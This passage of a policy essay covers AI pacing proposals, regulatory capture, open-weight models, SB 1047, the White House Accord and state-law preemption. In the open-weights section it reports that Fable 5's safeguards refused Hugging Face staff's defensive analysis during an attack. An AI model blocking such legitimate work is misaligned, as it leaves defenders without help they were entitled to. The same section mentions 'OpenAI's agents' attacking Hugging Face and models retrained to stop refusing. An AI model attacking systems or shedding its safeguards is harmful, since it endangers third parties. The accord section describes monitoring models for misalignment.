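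The example supports half of this. Suppose A is the United States and is far enough ahead to win 80% of the time when both sides make the same choice. It should then pause, even if China races, once a disaster would mean losing 240 points, down from 750 when the two were equal. But China, which expects to lose if both sides make the same choice, has more reason to gamble. It would join a pause only if a disaster meant losing at least 300 points, up from 150. A bigger lead therefore makes it easier for America to slow down alone. But Amodei also wants China to join, and a bigger lead makes China harder to persuade. The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism. Amodei's best answer is that China's refusal would matter less if America's lead were large enough.

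Bannon would cut China off from American chips, technology and training, and doesn't seek its cooperation. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that he is right about how much China gains from the United States. Without American models to learn from, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of seven. Cutting off chips as well should widen the gap, but probably not by enough to let Washington "take our time" for long.

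Sanders wants a treaty, the only one of the four policies that aims directly at getting both sides to pause. It also depends the most on verification. Gan's example is a particular problem for Sanders because he wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the agreement in the example fails within two years.

Amodei's policy is also hard to apply because nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely anxiety. For example, people point to China's electricity supply, although China is short of the chips needed to turn it into computing power. If any Chinese strength counts as a reason to wait, no lead will ever seem large enough to slow down.

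### China's response

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

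The most substantive objection came from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who said that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same issue in WYSO's report, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to computing power. One possible answer is that the two countries could cooperate only where neither gains from the other's failure.

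After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would discuss how to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Neither government wants terrorists to have such models, so neither has much reason to cheat. Bessent added that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. His claim supports Amodei's view of the lead, but it is unlikely to help persuade Beijing that the talks aren't meant to keep China behind.

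### Who gains from a slowdown

Sacks suspects that American companies want rules in order to hold back their domestic rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture half a century ago, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Regulation can hold back smaller rivals by imposing fixed costs. If testing and audits cost every AI company $50 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

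Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were positioning themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

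A slowdown would help Anthropic stay near the front of the industry, but it would also be expensive. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. It lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter. It also told investors in its prospectus about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Amodei's proposed speed limit would slow that cycle.

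Nvidia would lose from both halves of Amodei's plan, since slower development could mean fewer orders and chip controls close off the Chinese market. These interests did not change when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. But Nvidia also joined other investors in privately buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the time of the listing, so it profits if Anthropic does well.

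Companies that are behind have mixed interests. A licensing system might lock in the leaders' advantage, while a voluntary slowdown by the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up. Musk's actions fit these interests, though he may have had less self-interested reasons for them. The New Indian Express reports that in August he, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg each called Trump to try to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. In September Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

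### Checking the charge of regulatory capture

Almost any policy benefits somebody, so a motive proves little. Some observations would be more informative.

| Would support the charge | Would count against it |
|---|---|
| The company proposes rules that burden small rivals | It proposes rules only for the largest companies |
| It asks Congress to override stricter state laws | It lets states go further |
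| It started asking for rules once it was ahead | It asked before it was ahead |
| It gives up nothing unless rivals must too | It accepts costs that rivals don't |
| The government treats it kindly | The government punishes it |

On the first test Anthropic does well, because the law Amodei outlined in November exempts smaller companies.

Anthropic does worst on state laws. In September someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI law and required the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that any override should be narrow and come in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the text. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable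 and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard. By the end of November, Amodei opposed any broad override. The company moved in the right direction, but only after public criticism.

The timing counts against the charge, because Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars and had far less to protect.

Anthropic has also made expensive choices. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company in October, Amodei replied with a list of them, including delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that they were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

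The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline within days of its launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. This unfavorable treatment shows that Anthropic has not captured the government, though it could still be trying to.

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of why Anthropic warns about AI, but it is a good reason to read the company's draft laws closely, since the September bill would have suited Anthropic better than the public. Companies can also influence the debate more subtly by choosing its subject. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this familiar complaint to the Associated Press, citing AI that militaries already use to kill people.

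### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which the signatories wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They think Anthropic should take its own warnings more seriously, whereas Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger to bring about regulation.

The signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that Claude reportedly wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The signatories also cite the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, and allege that it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Some want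 AI to advance faster and others want it slowed down. Not all of them are neutral, since xAI competes with Anthropic. But the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic despite having taken money from the same effective altruist funder whose network Trump's allies accuse the company of serving.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. The closest it came was Amodei's message on the day of the listing, in which he promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion* reports him saying at the opening bell that the goal was to improve the whole industry, "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing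 at any given time". That is hard to reconcile with an Anthropic comment on Calvin's list, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Anthropic's structure makes the promise somewhat more credible. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't force the company to speed up. But it could still have to speed up to pay its computing bills.

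Anthropic is racing, as its critics say and as it has admitted, but that doesn't show that its warnings are insincere. In the second table, a company that fears disaster will still race if it expects its rivals to, and it will also call for an agreement that would let everyone stop. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same. The best test is whether Anthropic supports a specific bill that gives a regulator the power to block Anthropic's models. Amodei endorsed that power on 30 November, but the bill his company had circulated two months earlier would have left the decision to a court.

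## Open-weight models and the concentration of power

A regulator could block one of Anthropic's models because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Nobody has that kind of control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Supporters think open models stop a few companies from controlling AI, while critics think they give everyone permanent access to dangerous tools.

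### What a release permits

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold everything the model has learned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model has about 2.8 trillion of them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

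A bank that downloads a model's weights can train the model further and run it on its own machines, where no AI company sees its data. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral says companies can build cyber defences this way that suit their needs. But somebody else can train the same model to stop refusing harmful requests.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley 2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model, which people use over the internet, can change or withdraw it and see what they use it for. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these abilities. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public message board. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already copied the files.

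Running a large model is harder than copying it. K3.1 Pro's weights alone would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so most users will rent access from a hosting company. A government could order the hosts in its own country to stop offering it, but that would hold back casual users more than a well-funded criminal group or a foreign state. The order would also work only temporarily, because small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

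### Pacing, evaluators and shutdown orders

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. If the company published the model's weights during the wait, anyone else could immediately use them for AI research. The limit would therefore have to delay publication too.

A slowdown by the closed companies would also give open models time to catch up. If open models are four months behind and keep improving at the same rate, then four months into a halt, anyone could download a model as good as the best closed one. Catching up would probably take longer, because open developers learn from new closed models and a halt would mean there were none. Open releases would still use up some of the time that supporters of a slowdown want for studying powerful models before they spread.

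Embedded evaluators could observe training at an open-weight company just as they would at Anthropic. They couldn't track what people did with copies of the model after release, so evaluation before release matters more. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights. A longer delay, with independent testers and a real possibility of cancelling the release, is one of the few controls that would still let companies publish weights.

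A shutdown order is the hardest measure to apply to open-weight models. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, the model went offline within days. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). People who can edit a model and run it on their own computers could remove the switch. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but for open weights only blocking would help.

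The Trump administration has left open models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI, at least for now. It told American companies this at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The review therefore omits the models that a company couldn't withdraw if something went wrong. One practical justification is that Chinese developers, who make the most popular open models, probably wouldn't have volunteered.

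### The case for openness

On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to share a letter from 25 companies and groups. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* (2026).

The signers argued that open models prevent a few companies from keeping the gains from AI. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) summarises their argument that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and that customers needn't depend on a single supplier. Customers who think Moonshot charges too much for K3.1 Pro can run it themselves or pay another host. But Moonshot has kept some leverage, because its licence requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to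 the model and takes in more than $20 million a year.

Open weights spread access to models much more than they spread access to computing power. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. The public also depends on developers continuing to publish weights, since a company that releases one model can keep the next for itself.

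The signers also argued that open weights allow more scrutiny. "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe," they wrote, because such models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, and hardly any university could afford to train its own frontier model. The signers compared open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. The comparison is weaker for safety, because a programmer can read and correct source code, but nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. A corrected model also doesn't replace the faulty copies people already have.

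The best example for opponents of restricting open-weight models came from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but its safeguards couldn't distinguish their defensive work from an attack. They then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Companies with closed models could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders less restricted models, but a victim that has to apply during an attack may get access too late.

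Finally, open models give their makers influence. If Washington restricted American open models, developers around the world would still want free ones and build on China's. That is a good reason for the United States to support its own open models, but it does not show that Americans should have unrestricted access to Chinese ones. The signers opposed sweeping restrictions on those too.

### The case for limits

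According to NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026), the signers conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to track. AISI, the British testing body, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

The size of that risk depends partly on how good open models are. On Epoch AI's general index, they trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025. In the first months of 2026 the average gap was four months, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity they were six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI has estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Since Epoch AI's general figure rose while AISI's fell, it isn't clear whether the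 gap is closing.

The answer also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably a better guide. This is a reason for caution about Moonshot's own results, which place K3.1 Pro less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark.

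A less capable model can be more useful to a criminal if its safeguards do less to prevent misuse. AISI and its American counterpart tested K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. TechInformed notes that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal could therefore use Kimi K3 much as the testers did, but would first have to get around the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT.

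Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it by removing cyber-related data from its training text and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

Moonshot's filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove a refusal to recover an ability the model already has. But the filtering lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the new model still outperformed Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing and fixing it, so a developer probably can't filter out much more without making the model worse at ordinary coding.

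Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whenever a closed company builds a model that is better at hacking, this standard lets Moonshot release a more capable one too. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore also slow the rise in the hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable to release.

### What attackers have done so far

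On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, much of it designed to test defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools. In a separate report that month, the NCSC said Russian hackers were retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

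This supports the claim that open models help attackers, but the harm so far falls well short of catastrophe. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect. Because some attackers bought illicit access to hosted models, a ban on open weights would not have stopped all of them.

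Defenders can also find and fix weaknesses in the months before an open model catches up. But a fix can reveal the weakness. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

The case for limits would be much stronger if open models could help someone make a biological weapon. Software companies can patch a flaw in days, but vaccines take far longer, and one successful attack could kill a great many people. Amodei thinks biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks. If he is right, a government that waits for evidence of misuse will act only after the release it should have stopped.

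### SB 1047

California's legislature faced these questions in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerned "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

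Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the law.

Open-model developers objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies or answer for what strangers did with them. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would also have become responsible for the new version.

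The original developer would still have been responsible for modifications costing less than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. A company like Meta would have had to take reasonable care that nobody could cheaply turn its model into a weapon. The bill's supporters saw this as its purpose. Its opponents feared that companies could never be sure of meeting the duty and would stop publishing their best models.

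| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Scott Wiener | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all Democrats in Congress |
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li |
| Industry | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |

Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed California's SB 1047, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Musk said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Marc Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, though he and Musk had both endorsed Trump a month earlier, in July 2024. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, although the three had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

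The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that cost is a poor measure of danger, especially as training gets cheaper. But a law that also covered small models would have burdened open developers much more. California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

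### Who has changed position

Neither Andreessen nor LeCun has changed his view much. In 2023 Andreessen wrote that there should be no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and his firm signed the July 2026 letter. When Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation in November 2025, LeCun, who was about to leave Meta to start his own company, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought these people wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

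Huang wants both open and closed models at the frontier. His position suits Nvidia, which can sell chips to everyone who runs an open model, but it is also consistent with what he says about other countries building their own AI.

Meta has moved further away from open release. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta signed the 2026 letter, so it still supports open models as a policy, but it no longer promises to publish everything it builds.

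OpenAI's position is the least clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the first list of signers, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Yet *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversations with the administration. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

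The White House has supported American open models since its AI plan of July 2025 but is less friendly to Chinese ones. In July 2026 it considered sanctions over alleged theft of American technology and reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a general ban. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the White House had not put any of the Chinese developers on the government's trade blacklist. Zhou instead describes support for American competitors and bans on government purchases.

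### Power and misuse on the left and the right

Neither Republican nor Democratic ideology determines whether concentrated power or misuse is the worse danger. People who fear concentrated power mostly distrust a few large organisations, while those who fear misuse mostly worry about the few strangers among millions who might do harm.

On the left, Lina Khan, Joe Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, argued in 2024 that open models could free start-ups from dependence on large companies. On the right, JD Vance, then a senator, wrote that year that one of AI's biggest risks was that partisans would build left-wing bias into it, and that the solution was open source. Khan worried about prices and competition and Vance about political control, but both saw open models as protection against the same companies.

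Fear of misuse crosses party lines too. After the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg, worried that people would use the model for fraud, malware and harassment. Hawley also distrusts large technology companies as much as anyone in the Senate. He can hold both views because he would restrain those companies by law, without relying on competition from open models.

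That solution depends on trusting the government. Amodei wants officials to be able to block models, but he fears that a state with powerful AI could watch every citizen or use automated weapons against its own people. He would therefore limit the blocking power to four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Someone who doubts those protections would hold has a good reason to prefer open weights, even if they accept everything the NCSC says about attackers.

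The populists face a harder choice. Sanders wants the public to share in AI companies' profits, but free models would reduce those profits, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would be very difficult to enforce once anyone had published a superintelligent model's weights. Bannon fears "technofeudalism" but also wants to keep Chinese AI out of the country. Because most of the popular open models are Chinese, excluding them all would leave Americans more dependent on the companies whose power he fears.

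## Who should set the limits

Josh Hawley wants Congress to restrain AI companies by law, Jensen Huang would leave most decisions to the companies, and Donald Trump prefers arrangements that depend on him. States, the Pentagon and foreign governments also claim a say.

| Authority | Who favours it | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Huang; Trump, for now | Only their own conduct | They can drop a promise when it becomes expensive |
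| States | Most Democrats, populist Republicans | Disclosure and incident reports, backed by fines | Congress can override them |
| Congress | Amodei, Sanders, Hawley | Almost anything, including a halt to training | It has passed no frontier AI law |
| The president | Trump; Bannon, until Congress acts | Federal purchasing, export controls | The next president can reverse it |
| The military as a customer | Pete Hegseth | The terms of its own contracts | It wants fewer limits on its own use of AI |
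| International bodies | Sanders, Altman, the British government | Only what governments agree to | The White House rejects global governance of AI |

### Companies, and the objection to Amodei

Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace of frontier AI development. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei puts Anthropic's commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

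Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that resists. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator working alongside the staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he thinks the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

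A law would solve only part of this problem. Government inspectors would also earn much less than Anthropic's engineers, and some would hope to join the company later. But an inspector who could stop a training run wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill, and Congress could make inspectors wait a few years before working for a company they had inspected.

Karpf is less convincing when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because both essays on pacing called for regulation. In the second, Amodei called the company's voluntary measures "first steps" towards following such a law, and said he hopes to formalise them over time. Congress may take years to act, and a company that waited would do nothing in the meantime. Legislators can also learn from a trial whether, for example, a 14-day wait before using a new model in research is workable.

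Voluntary measures risk making a law look unnecessary. Karpf adds that the government doesn't need to wait for Congress. He cites Lina Khan, who thinks her former agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

### The White House Accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

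Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of the two-page accord. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The controls apply after release and also during training, which a rule about unsafe products would miss.

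The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

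The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore write weak standards, choose who checks them, and still meet every deadline. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen fits this arrangement at least as well as it fits Amodei's.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. His task force sounded stricter in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the accord creates no legal penalty for companies that break it.

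The agreement still committed Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to outside audits, which Anthropic's example had not done. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

A president can put a lot of pressure on companies without any law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that when Huang resigned from Nvidia, Trump lobbied the directors, who reinstated Huang 11 days later. A president with that much influence could probably make companies take the accord seriously. But he could ignore it, and his successor may have other priorities.

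### What the state laws require

The strongest American rules for frontier AI are state laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, apart from some differences in which companies it covers and how the state enforces it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

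These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. They don't let a state block a model that fails a test, a power Amodei wants regulators to have. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but Anthropic, whose revenue runs at more than $50 billion a year, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. A company would probably worry more about the publicity, or about someone using its broken promises against it in court.

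Seven other states have introduced similar bills. Of the nine bills in total, Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

### The fight over preemption

The technology industry wants federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of state rights.

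The opposition included Bernie Sanders, left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, sent congressional leaders a protest letter that 16 other governors also signed. Hawley and fellow Republican senators Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled.

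Ted Cruz, who strongly backed the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise failed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards, said everyone had realised by the early hours of the morning that the moratorium would lose. Senators who had supported it therefore had little reason to back it publicly. The vote shows that a bipartisan coalition could stop preemption, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

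After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, the administration tried to do so by executive action. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The order exempted child safety laws.

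Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Many legal experts agree, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to override state laws. But an order that loses in court can still discourage state legislators, who may not want to pay for a lawsuit or lose federal money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework had seven priorities, including child protection, free speech and preemption of state law, and proposed no new regulatory body. Smith objects that the framework left out transparency, algorithmic bias and most of data privacy. If Congress had followed it, federal law would have removed state disclosure rules without replacing them.

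In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The industry's best argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, says conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the group's guess about how much state laws slow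 adoption.

The argument is much weaker for frontier safety. Nine similar bills are a small part of the 1,134, and they apply to large developers that can afford lawyers.

### Republicans for state laws, Democrats against strict ones

Some Republicans defend state AI laws because they distrust Washington, and others because they want to protect children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, "We don't beta-test on our kids." She had just helped pass a child protection law when she heard about the moratorium. The Texas legislature normally meets every two years, so she couldn't have responded until 2027.

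Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, defends state AI laws but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He calls states "laboratories of democracy" and objects to freezing their laws for even three years, which he considers "a lifetime in AI". His own bill, which he withdrew this year and plans to bring back, would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He may see the bill as a stopgap until Congress acts.

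Some Democrats have blocked or weakened state rules. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. In May 2026 Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. The new law relies on notifying people, and EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, but no court had ruled. Colorado's change suggests that federal pressure can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, though the state may have had other reasons.

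Democratic governors don't all give way. In Connecticut, Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft in June combined twice-yearly audits of frontier companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

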